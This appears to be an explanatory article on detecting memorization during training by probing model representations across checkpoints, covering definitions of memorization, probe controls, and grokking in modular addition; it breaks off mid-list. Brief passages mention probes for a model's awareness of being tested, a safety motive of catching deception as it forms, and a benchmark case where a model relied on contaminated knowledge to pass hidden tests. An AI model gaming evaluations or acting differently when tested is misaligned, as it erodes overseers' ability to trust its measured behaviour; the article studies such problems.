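# Detecting memorization during training by probing how a model's representations develop

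## What does it mean for a model to memorize instead of compute, and why look inside during training?

Developmental probing is a descriptive label for taking the same measurement of a neural network's internals at many points in training, to follow how the network comes to solve its task. Researchers publish this work under other names, including probing across training, progress measures, training dynamics and developmental interpretability. One proposed use is to find out during training whether a network is storing its training examples or learning something that will also work on new ones. The two can look the same from outside for a long time.

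Suppose a network is trained to add two whole numbers between 0 and 99, using 3,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs. It could get all 3,000 right by storing a table of answers, in which 37 + 48 goes with 85, but the table would not help with the other 7,000. It could instead learn to add, which would let it answer those as well.

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training feeds in examples, measures the error in the answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over thousands or millions of steps. The error on the 3,000 pairs falls to zero whether the network uses a table or addition. Engineers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. They also keep some examples out of training to test the network on later. Here, these held-out data are the 7,000 missing pairs.

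A representation is the list of numbers that one layer of the network produces for a given input. If the network is given 37 and 48 to add, a middle layer might produce 128 numbers, which later layers turn into an answer. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from those numbers, such as whether the sum needs a carry. A network that has learned to add has a generalizing computation, which is an internal procedure that gives correct answers on inputs outside the training data.

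### Three meanings of "memorization"

Researchers use the word for at least three things, and arguments about memorization often go wrong because the parties have different ones in mind.

One form of memorization is fitting arbitrary labels. If someone replaced every sum in a training set with a random number, there would be no addition to learn, and a network could get the training set right only by storing the answers. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran this kind of test on image classifiers in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). With true labels, their network for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, reached 100% accuracy on the training images and about 86% on held-out ones. With random labels and the same settings, it again reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on held-out ones, about what guessing would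 give. On ImageNet, with a million images and 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Random labels increased training time only by a small constant factor. A near-perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that a network has learned a rule.

They also randomized only some of the labels. The networks still fit all the training labels, and held-out error rose steadily as the share of random labels increased. A single network learned whatever pattern remained and also memorized the exceptions, which complicates any attempt to classify a whole network as either "memorizing" or "computing".

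Researchers still debate why networks with room to store every answer so often learn the pattern instead. *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview essay, favours the explanation that the two solutions compete, and that rules tend to form faster because all the examples a rule fits consistently reinforce it, while only one example reinforces a stored answer. But in grokking, where held-out accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has become near perfect, the stored answers form first.

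In work on language models, memorization also came to mean reciting a text word for word. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, which gives the model 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a training document and checks whether it continues with exactly the next 50. The result can mislead because some text is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran a shorter, 10-token version on Wikipedia articles with OLMo 2 32B, a language model whose training data are public. The model reproduced about 7.5% of the passages it had trained on and about 1.8% of comparable passages it had never seen, so roughly a quarter of the apparent recitation was ordinary predictability. They also show that a published method that searches for a prompt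 to draw out a target text succeeds on Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take, but succeeds equally on a remark that another athlete made long after the model's training ended. A failed attempt doesn't prove that a text wasn't memorized either, since a model can encode a text that no prompt happens to bring out.

The third meaning compares two worlds. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined the memorization of a training example *x* as

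mem(*x*) = P(right on *x*, when trained with *x*) − P(right on *x*, when trained without *x*)

where the probabilities run over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights. The usual name is counterfactual memorization. For the pair 37 + 48, a network that stores a table is right almost every time if the pair was in training. If it was not, the network can only guess among the 199 possible sums, so the score is about 0.995. A network that adds is right either way and scores 0. Feldman suggests treating an example as memorized when the score passes some fixed level such as 0.5.

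Leaving out examples one at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training thousands of models on random 70% subsets, so that each example was in some models' training data and not in others'. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for the smaller CIFAR-100. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, did the same for text, with 400 small language models per dataset, each trained on a random quarter of the documents. An announcement in capital letters had a counterfactual memorization score of 0.65. A templated report on stock options scored only 0.036, because dozens of near-copies remain in the training data when one copy is removed. A model may therefore recite a much-copied text perfectly even though the text's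 score is near zero.

The term "memorization" is best reserved for this last sense of getting an example right only because it was in the training data. This sense distinguishes a lookup table from a general rule more clearly than the others do. But it describes a training procedure averaged over many runs, so it can't be measured from a single checkpoint of an expensive model. Substitutes that need less compute are still a research topic, as in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026).

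### Shortcuts are something else

If the collection contained only pairs that need no carrying, such as 32 + 45, a network could add the tens and the units separately and ignore carries. It would get every training pair right, and every held-out pair from the same collection. But given 37 + 48, it would answer 75 instead of 85.

| How the network answers | 32 + 45 (in training) | 51 + 26 (held out, no carry) | 37 + 48 (needs a carry) | Memorization score of 32 + 45 |
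|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up a table | right | wrong | wrong | near 1 |
| Adds columns, ignores carries | right | right | wrong | 0 |
| Adds | right | right | right | 0 |

The middle row is a shortcut, a rule that works on the training distribution but fails when an accidental correlation breaks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) similarly sorts decision rules by how far from the training data they keep working. In its toy experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. In a medical example, a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize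 the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate. It did poorly on scans from new hospitals.

Deleting any single X-ray would not change that failure, so counterfactual memorization cannot detect it. A shortcut does generalize up to a point, so an internal diagnostic that separates stored answers from computed ones may well classify a shortcut as computed.

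### When storing is the right thing to do

A model that correctly gives a phone number or a minor poet's birthplace must have stored it, since neither can be worked out from other facts. Addition is at the other extreme, because one procedure works for every case.

Most real tasks lie somewhere in between, and Feldman argues that good performance on these can also require memorization because natural data have a long tail. Pictures of birds, for example, fall into many small groups (this species, from behind, in foliage), and a typical dataset contains just one example from many of these groups. A learner that stores that one example will probably do better on the rest of its group, but storing it gains nothing if the group is so rare that it never comes up again. A single example isn't enough to distinguish a useful group from an outlier or a mislabelled picture, so the learner has to store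 them all. Feldman calculates the effect for 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, with group sizes following Zipf's law (the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*). About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their group. A learner that does not fit them does about 7% worse than the best achievable, whose error is about 15%.

Feldman and Zhang looked for this effect in real networks. In ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples had a memorization score of 0.3 or more. Removing them lowered accuracy by 3.4%, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by 2.6%. The difference is modest, but it is evidence that memorized examples aren't junk. They also found 1,462 test images, about 3% of the test set, on which at least one memorized training image clearly affected accuracy, and for most of these only one did. A later survey, *Trustworthy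 Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that the theory relies on settings that may not carry over to more typical datasets.

Memorization can also be harmless. The overview essay describes "benign" cases in which a network stores oddities but uses the general pattern for any input that is not close to one of them. Memorizing a wrong label is harmful when the example comes from a large, well-covered group, because the other examples would have given the right answer. Memorization is a privacy problem when the stored text is somebody's medical record. The problem that matters most for developmental probing occurs when a task has a rule and users rely on the network to have learned it, but the network has stored a table of answers instead.

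### What accuracy can miss

Feldman also proves that the memorization score, averaged over the training examples and over datasets, equals the expected gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data from the same source. Anyone with a held-out set can estimate that gap in minutes, which seems to make internal measurements unnecessary. For the network that adds, testing the other 7,000 pairs is enough to tell whether it memorized, so a probe would be wasted effort.

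The equality is only as good as the held-out data, which usually share the accidents of the training data. Random splitting guarantees this, so if no training pair needs a carry, no held-out pair does either. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) reports a realistic case in which networks looked for tumours in infrared images of prostate tissue. The networks reached 76.4% accuracy on held-out patients. This looked bad only because networks given ordinary stained images of the same tissue reached 83.9%, although the infrared images contain more information. When the researchers blurred each infrared image down to a single average spectrum and retrained, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, which showed that the networks had been making almost no use of the shapes in the images.

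Contamination is a different failure, in which the test questions are already in the training data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models trained with copies of a mathematics test mixed into their data. Scores rose with the number of copies, and tests on altered versions of the questions showed that the gain came from memorization. Contamination also happens in practice. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a leading programming test. Every frontier model it checked could reproduce the original human-written fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some of the tasks. One of OpenAI's models had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. For one of these, the hidden tests required a parameter name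 missing from the task description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had learned the name from the software's release notes.

Better tests exist, but they are expensive to build. For that programming test, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. A later audit of 138 problems that a model often failed found material flaws in 59.4% of them. Someone also has to think of a shortcut before they can test for it. A test for missing carries takes a minute to write, but only someone who suspects that carries are missing will write it.

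In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that two models can behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. "Identically" here means on the inputs someone has tried. If the models agreed on every possible input, the difference would hardly matter.

### Where the idea came from

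The random-label experiments showed that the training score can't be used to distinguish memorizing from learning. At about the same time, Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, described a way to look inside the model. They attached simple classifiers, called probes, to every layer of an image network and compared them to thermometers, which take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. They proposed using probes to monitor training and to find faults in a bad model.

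For several years most researchers still applied probes to finished models. Naomi Saphra (2021) objected in her doctoral thesis, *Training Dynamics of Neural Language Models*, that nobody could explain why language models work so well without analysing how they train. Her 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, argued that a structure in a finished network may be a leftover, like the human tailbone. It may have had a function earlier in training and have none now. She recommended repeating any analysis on several checkpoints. In her own work, for example, text classifiers had settled into distinct clusters that generalized differently, and one cluster might have held only slower runs on their way to the other. The checkpoints showed that some models did move to the better cluster, while those at the centre of either one became more firmly attached to it. She also warned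 that observing training is not enough to support causal claims, which need interventions.

Also in 2023, researchers working on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of how models with redundant parameters learn, proposed a research agenda called developmental interpretability. They conjectured that much of a network's structure forms in sudden transitions during training, and their motive was safety. An observer can extrapolate from gradual changes but not sudden ones, so it would be useful to detect a transition as it happens and intervene or stop the run before a dangerous capability or a habit of deception has formed. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, compares checking a finished model to an autopsy. The hope of intervening earlier is reasonable, but Barez and colleagues point out that the idea that understanding a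 model's mechanisms leads to a safer model is largely untested.

Applied to memorization, the hope rests on two claims. The first is that a stored table, a shortcut and a generalizing computation leave different traces inside the network, and that we can measure the difference. A result from Feldman and Zhang at least suggests where to look. They tried a version of their method that needs less compute, in which they kept the deeper layers of a fully trained network fixed and retrained only the last layer on random subsets of the data. It failed completely at detecting the memorized examples, and they concluded that most memorization happens in the deep representation.

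The second claim is that the traces can be read early enough for someone to change the data, adjust the training settings or abandon the run. This could be false even if the first claim is true. A trace that appears only after held-out accuracy has moved may help explain a network, but it is too late to serve as a warning.

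## How do you probe a model throughout training, and when does the reading mislead?

The first step is to choose a property that a network must work out if it computes its answers but does not need if it looks them up. For the network that adds two numbers, the carry is a poor choice. Whether 37 + 48 needs a carry depends only on whether 7 and 8 total at least 10. If a representation merely contains the two last digits, a probe can weight each digit by its value, add them and compare the total with 10, so it would succeed even on an untrained network.

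The last digit of the sum is a better choice. The sums 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 both end in 0, while 0 + 5 and 5 + 0 both end in 5. A probe that adds up separate evidence from each digit can't get all four right, because both pairs contain the same digits in the same positions and so give the same total evidence for "ends in 0". If such a probe succeeds, the network has already combined the digits. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) sets similar conditions for probing a computed value: the model must produce the value internally, the model's behaviour must depend on it in a testable way, and it must not appear directly in the prompt.

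A network that stores a table also combines the digits, but only for the pairs it has stored, so the informative test uses the 7,000 pairs it never trained on. If a probe finds the last digit for the 3,000 training pairs but not for the others, the network is probably looking up its answers.

Next, the researcher needs matched examples, which differ in the chosen property and as little else as possible. For language models, these are often pairs of sentences. *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects* used pairs such as "Chad slows the cart" and "Chad disappears the cart" to test for one kind of grammatical error. The researcher runs every example through a saved checkpoint and records the representation at each layer. A language model produces one representation per token, so the researcher must decide whether to average them or keep only one, such as the last.

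Then the researcher trains a probe on some of the examples. A linear probe has the form

*p*(*y* | *h*) = softmax(*Ah* + *b*)

where *h* is the representation and *y* the property. The matrix *A* has one row of weights for each possible answer, so *Ah* + *b* gives each answer a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. For ten possible digits and a representation of 128 numbers, *A* has 1,280 weights. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*, and the network itself stays frozen.

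The researcher tests the probe on examples that were not used to train it. Both sentences of a matched pair should stay on the same side of the split, since otherwise their shared wording can raise the probe's accuracy. The researcher repeats this for every layer of every checkpoint and plots accuracy against training step. Pythia, a family of open language models, has 154 checkpoints per model, so probing every layer of a 24-layer version for one property takes 3,696 probes.

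The curves should include step 0, when the weights are still random. Random networks scramble their input but don't erase it, so probes can do surprisingly well on them. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) found that probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, scored above 60% on an untrained language model. In other cases the baseline is low. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* (Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues, 2026) found that distances inside a speech model had a correlation of 0.2 with differences in how people articulate vowels before training, and 0.75 after.

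### Which checkpoints, and which probe?

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, on nine language tasks over 2 million training steps. The earliest published checkpoint came from step 20,000, and by then the model had almost finished improving on many of the tasks, so they retrained the early part and saved 29 more checkpoints. These showed that the steep improvement happened between steps 1,000 and 10,000, in the first 0.5% of training.

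Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000. Dense early checkpoints don't help with grokking, where the interesting change comes late. Checkpoint spacing also limits any claim about early warning. If checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, researchers can't reliably tell whether an internal change came 300 steps before a jump in held-out accuracy or 300 steps after it.

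You can train a fresh probe at each checkpoint or reuse one from an earlier checkpoint. A reused probe can fail even when the network has kept the information, because the network can move it to a different combination of its 128 numbers. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured this movement as the angle between the directions that successive probes used, where 0° means no change and 90° means nothing in common. The angle from one checkpoint to the next was about 45° during the steep phase and still 5–20° near the end of training, although the scores had levelled off. Between runs that started from different random weights, it was more than 80° at the same step, so a single probe is unlikely to work on every future training run.

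*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compares frozen and freshly trained probes in a model undergoing reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe trained on the original model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of fresh probes fell only to 0.792. The frozen probe showed about twice the decline, but the comparison can't establish how much of the difference is due to representations moving and how much to lost information.

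Probes carried over from one checkpoint to another do much better in some settings, especially late in a model's development. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of OLMo models by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones). The similarity was at least 0.998 among the three stages after pre-training, but between those stages and the base model it was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe trained at step 200,000 still scored about 0.75 on the final checkpoint, where 0.5 is chance. That probe predicted whether the model would succeed on benchmark questions, a looser target than a specific property.

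Training a new probe at each checkpoint is the safer default, because it tests whether the information is there at all. But each new probe may rely on a different feature, and a flat accuracy curve would hide that change. Also running a probe trained at an earlier checkpoint takes almost no extra compute and would often reveal the change.

### The probe may be doing the memorizing

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can memorize too. In the addition example, there are only 100 combinations of two last digits. A large enough probe could learn all 100 answers from the digits alone, and we could then mistake its accuracy for evidence that the network can add.

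*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes checking a probe with a control task, which keeps the inputs and the set of possible answers but gives each input a fixed answer chosen at random. In the addition example, 7 and 8 might always go with the answer 3, and 2 and 6 always with 9. There is no rule to find, so a probe can do well only by learning the assignments. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose a large probe gets 97% on real last digits and 94% on random ones. Its selectivity is only 3 points, so the 97% is weak evidence about the network. If a linear probe gets 96% and 35%, its selectivity is 61 points, and its 96% is much stronger evidence.

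Hewitt and Liang found a similar contrast when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. Their control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Shrinking the probe's hidden layer barely reduced its accuracy and made it much more selective. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a probe during its training, was then the most popular way to constrain probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective. The control also changed a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points of accuracy, but the second was 5.4 points more selective, perhaps because individual words are easier to recognize from the first. Comparisons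 between checkpoints could change in the same way, so a developmental study needs the control at every checkpoint.

Selectivity can also mislead, because it assumes that any success on random labels is due to the probe, when the representation might make those labels easy to learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would rank it as the worst probe in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. According to the survey by Barez and colleagues, low selectivity means that we can't tell what the probe has exploited, so it doesn't show that the property is absent.

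*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) measures a probe's memorization without inventing labels, by comparing its accuracy on words that appeared in its training sentences with its accuracy on similar words that did not. On a translation model's plain word vectors, a linear probe trained on 50 sentences scored 98.5% on seen words and 74.3% on unseen ones. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank to 5.4 points, and for representations that took the whole sentence into account, it vanished. More training data alone therefore reduces memorization if the probe is linear.

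A control should preserve whatever shortcut the probe could exploit, which isn't always the identity of a word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from different points in a model's written reasoning to predict which ones would let the model solve a task when copied into a direct answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognizing position alone. The study therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 of its main probes beat that control.

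### Accuracy ignores effort

Two probes can reach the same accuracy even if one learned a simple pattern and the other needed much more data to learn a complicated rule. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difference as the length of a message. Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob in as few bits as possible. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits she needs. Accuracy treats a correct prediction the same whether the probe gave the label a probability of 0.99 or 0.6, but sending the label takes about 0.014 bits in the first case and 0.74 bits in the second.

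Bob doesn't have the probe at the start, so the message has to pay for that as well. In the "online" version, Alice sends a first small block of labels without any help. Both of them train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1 | their representations)

where *t*₁ is the number of labels in the first block, *K* is the number of possible answers, and *p*ᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If a representation makes the property obvious, the probe becomes good after a few examples and the later blocks cost little. Voita and Titov also use a second version, which charges directly for the complexity of the probe, and it gives similar results.

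On ELMo's first layer, the probe's description length was 85,000 bits for real parts of speech and 470,000 for random tags, a much larger gap than in accuracy, which was 97.5% and 91.9%. On the plain word vectors below that layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags, at 96.3% against 93.7%, but their description length was still 1.6 times as large. For those vectors, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in 8 of 10 probe designs, while description length never did. Changing the probe's random seed even changed which of two layers had the higher accuracy.

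This makes description length useful for studying how representations develop, where accuracy often reaches its ceiling early. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the description length for parts of speech kept falling after the probe's score had levelled off around step 10,000. The online version with Voita and Titov's blocks needs more compute, since it trains ten probes where an ordinary measurement trains one. A short description length also doesn't show whether the probe has found the intended property or something correlated with it.

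### Reading the words

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examines probes meant to detect a language model's awareness of being tested. The usual method takes the average representation for prompts that announce a test, subtracts the average for prompts that look like ordinary use, and treats the result as the direction for "being tested". Noël wrote six versions of each kind of wording, which made 36 combinations, and placed them around identical task text. Two directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 when the wordings differed.

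The wording of the prompts also changed the conclusions. In a family of four models, the correlation between the score and model size was +0.94 with one wording and −0.82 with another, though only the ordinary-use half of the prompts differed. Wording might also affect whether the score rises or falls across checkpoints. Keeping the prompts fixed throughout a run doesn't solve that, so a study should repeat its curves with several wordings. Noël estimates that comparing models takes about nine, on fairly charitable assumptions. The examples used to score such probes were a separate problem, because a classifier that only counted words could separate the two classes with a score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect.

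Probes for images take similar shortcuts. Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, trained probes to report the colour of a particular node in a diagram. Some scored almost perfectly by reporting whatever colour was in their patch of the image, without locating the node. The researchers fixed this by adding diagrams in which the node was missing and "absent" was the correct answer.

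For text, the most useful remedy is to test the probe on examples that share no cue words with its training examples. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) did this with moral judgements. Its dataset has 200 sentence pairs in which the action stays the same but a mild word changes its moral status, as when someone lies to her parents to "protect" or to "humiliate" her brother. The pairs fall into four patterns, depending on whether the motive, target, consequence or roles change. A probe trained on three patterns and tested on the fourth has almost no familiar cue words to rely on. On the finished OLMo-2 1B, a small open language model, the probe averaged 84.8% on this test, while a word-counting classifier fell to 59.8%. These results are good evidence that the representation captures something about the whole sentence.

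### Decodable is not the same as used

Even a flawless probe shows only that a property is decodable, meaning that a probe can find it in the representation. The model uses the property if changing it changes the model's output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for use in *Amnesic Probing* by deleting properties from BERT's representations. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the altered representation to BERT's output layer and checked whether it still predicted the right word.

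Removing part-of-speech information cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%, so the drop came mainly from losing the part-of-speech information. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, against 59% for guessing, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy had practically no correlation with how much the model depended on the property.

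The method misses anything a linear probe can't find, and it also removes anything correlated with the property. For grammatical relations between words, it removed 738 directions, but removing 738 random ones was almost as destructive, so we can conclude little from that result. The researchers also suggest that BERT may have used the phrase boundaries in a layer before the one where they deleted them. When they repeated the experiment with the target word hidden from BERT, as in its original training, removing phrase starts did lower its score by 0.8 points.

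The carry is a real example of this problem. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes probes that detected the carries in multi-digit problems with similar accuracy across layers and models. But pushing the representation along the probe's direction didn't change the carries in the model's calculation correctly. This failure doesn't show whether the model wasn't using that information or was using it in a form that the probe's direction didn't match.

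The gap can also appear in a model's answers. Yoshida and colleagues found that probes could detect from a model's representations which way an arrow pointed in a diagram, but the model itself answered correctly only 53.9% of the time, against 50% for guessing. When they corrupted the representations where the probes had succeeded, they found that the model did depend on them for some properties.

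Researchers can also intervene across checkpoints by copying internal states from one into another. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies how post-training changes what models do with information about a text's authorship. Probes transferred between the early and late versions with little loss, at least on the tokens of the text itself, so that information had hardly changed. Copying states between versions transferred the change in behaviour when the states came from positions after the text, from the middle of the network onward. Post-training had mostly changed how the model read out information it already had.

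A network might contain the beginnings of a procedure for adding while still answering from memorized examples. A probe would then recover the correct sum for held-out pairs that the network gets wrong. The probed representation could be an early sign of generalization or a by-product that the network never uses. Only an intervention on that representation at the same checkpoint can show whether the output depends on it yet.

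### When accuracy stops moving

Another difficulty, which Reblitz-Richardson's study addresses, is that a probe can reach its ceiling very early in training. The study covers 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B, taken every 1,000 steps from 0 to 36,000. The main probe separates 240 pairs of sentences that differ in one morally loaded word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then stayed flat.

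To see whether anything was still changing, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the representations and recorded how much it took to break the probe. A layer's "critical noise" is the smallest of five noise levels (0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10) at which the probe's accuracy falls below 60%, so a low value means the layer is fragile. If none of the levels is enough, the layer gets a value of 10.

| Step | Probe accuracy | Critical noise, all layers | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
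|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.0% | 0.77 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 72.8% | 7.81 | 4.4 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 4,000 | 94.1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 94.3% | 7.90 | 7.2 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 20,000 | 95.0% | 7.40 | 2.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 36,000 | 95.4% | 6.12 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 10 |

While accuracy stayed flat, the early layers seemed to become much more fragile and the late ones stayed robust. Five checkpoints of a larger model, OLMo-3 7B, showed a similar contrast between early and late layers, but the average moved differently, rising from 2.68 to 5.14 by step 353,000 and then holding steady.

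The study also compares when different properties appear, defining onset as the first checkpoint at which accuracy averages 70% across layers. Single moral words reached it at step 1,000, positive or negative adjectives at step 2,000, the compositional pairs, in which the judgement depends on the whole sentence, at step 5,000, and grammatical errors at step 6,000. This order may only reflect how well individual words predict the answer, rather than show that the model learned words before meanings, because a word-counting classifier's accuracy falls in the same order, from 86% for single moral words to 59% for grammar. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and relies on the test with unfamiliar patterns instead. On that test, accuracy was 55% before training, passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off near 82% around step 9,000.

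The onset for compositional pairs is also uncertain. It came at step 4,000 with two of the four random seeds and at step 7,000 with the other two. The seeds changed only how the sentence pairs were split for training and testing the probe. All four used the same training run, so they can't show how much the onset would vary if someone trained the model again. The other three onsets rest on a single split of the data. Average critical noise on the compositional pairs fell from 4.65 at step 7,000 to 2.46 at step 30,000, a larger change than the variation between seeds. But accuracy on these pairs was only about 77%, so it didn't take much noise to push it below 60%.

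The study's fine-tuning experiment is the part closest to memorization. Reblitz-Richardson took the checkpoint from step 1,000 and trained it further on one of three texts: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or Darwin. Probe accuracy was nearly the same for all three, at 74%, 75% and 75%, but average critical noise was 7.38 for the stories, 6.94 for Darwin and 5.63 for the repeated statements. The model's error on the repeated statements fell from 5.5 to 1.0, much more than on the other texts, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that memorizing templates produced a fragile representation.

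That result would be encouraging for developmental probing if it held up, but it is small. The study counts 6 fragile layers out of 16 for the stories, 7 for Darwin and 10 for the statements. The three averages are exactly what one gets if each fragile layer has a value of 3 and every other layer has 10. The difference between the statements and Darwin is therefore three layers dropping by one level on a coarse scale. The study reports only one run per text, and the texts ranged from 247,000 to 500,000 tokens.

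A more basic problem is that Reblitz-Richardson added noise without scaling it to the size of the numbers in each layer. If every number in a layer were ten times as large, a retrained probe could be just as accurate, but it would take ten times as much noise to break it. The layer would look more robust even though its information hadn't changed. In many language models the numbers do grow with depth, because each layer adds its output to the total from earlier layers. That growth alone could produce the contrast between early and late layers, and a change in size during training could produce the trend over time.

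Reblitz-Richardson argues that the scale is fixed because each measurement uses one probe on one layer of one checkpoint. This is true of a single measurement, but the main finding compares layers and checkpoints. The fine-tuning result is less affected, since it compares the same layers after training from the same starting point, but the three texts could still have changed the scale by different amounts. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges the scaling problem but had not yet run the obvious control, which is to set the noise as a fraction of the typical size of the numbers in each layer at each checkpoint. The range of noise levels should also extend well past 10. The late layers sit at that maximum from step 1,000 on, so their robustness could look stable only because the measurement has reached a ceiling again.

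## What changes inside a small network when it stops memorizing?

Networks trained on modular addition are the best-understood example of moving from memorizing to computing, because researchers know which algorithm they end up using. In modular addition, numbers wrap around as on a clock, starting again from 0 when they reach a fixed value called the modulus. With a modulus of 5, for example, 2 + 4 is 1.

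In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report the delayed jump that they named grokking. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete tables of operations such as modular addition and division. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 3 comes after 2. For division modulo 97, the network trained on half the table and fitted those examples almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. On the held-out half, it barely improved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly everything right.

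The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the network trained on 25–30% of a table of combined permutations, removing another 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40–50%. With much more data, training and held-out accuracy rose almost together. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, more than halved the data needed to generalize compared with most other changes to training. But on some operations, such as *x*³ + *xy*² + *y*, the network never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table. An observer therefore can't tell from a long plateau whether held-out accuracy will later jump.

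### The algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network generalized after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They then analyzed the trained network and found that it performs addition as rotation around a circle.

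Suppose the numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle, so that each number is an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the wrapping. The network does this in three steps:

1. It turns *a* into cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and does the same for *b*. Here *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, and the whole number *k* is the frequency, which sets how far around the circle each step of 1 goes.
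2. It combines them with the identities cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*) and sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is largest when *c* is the correct sum.

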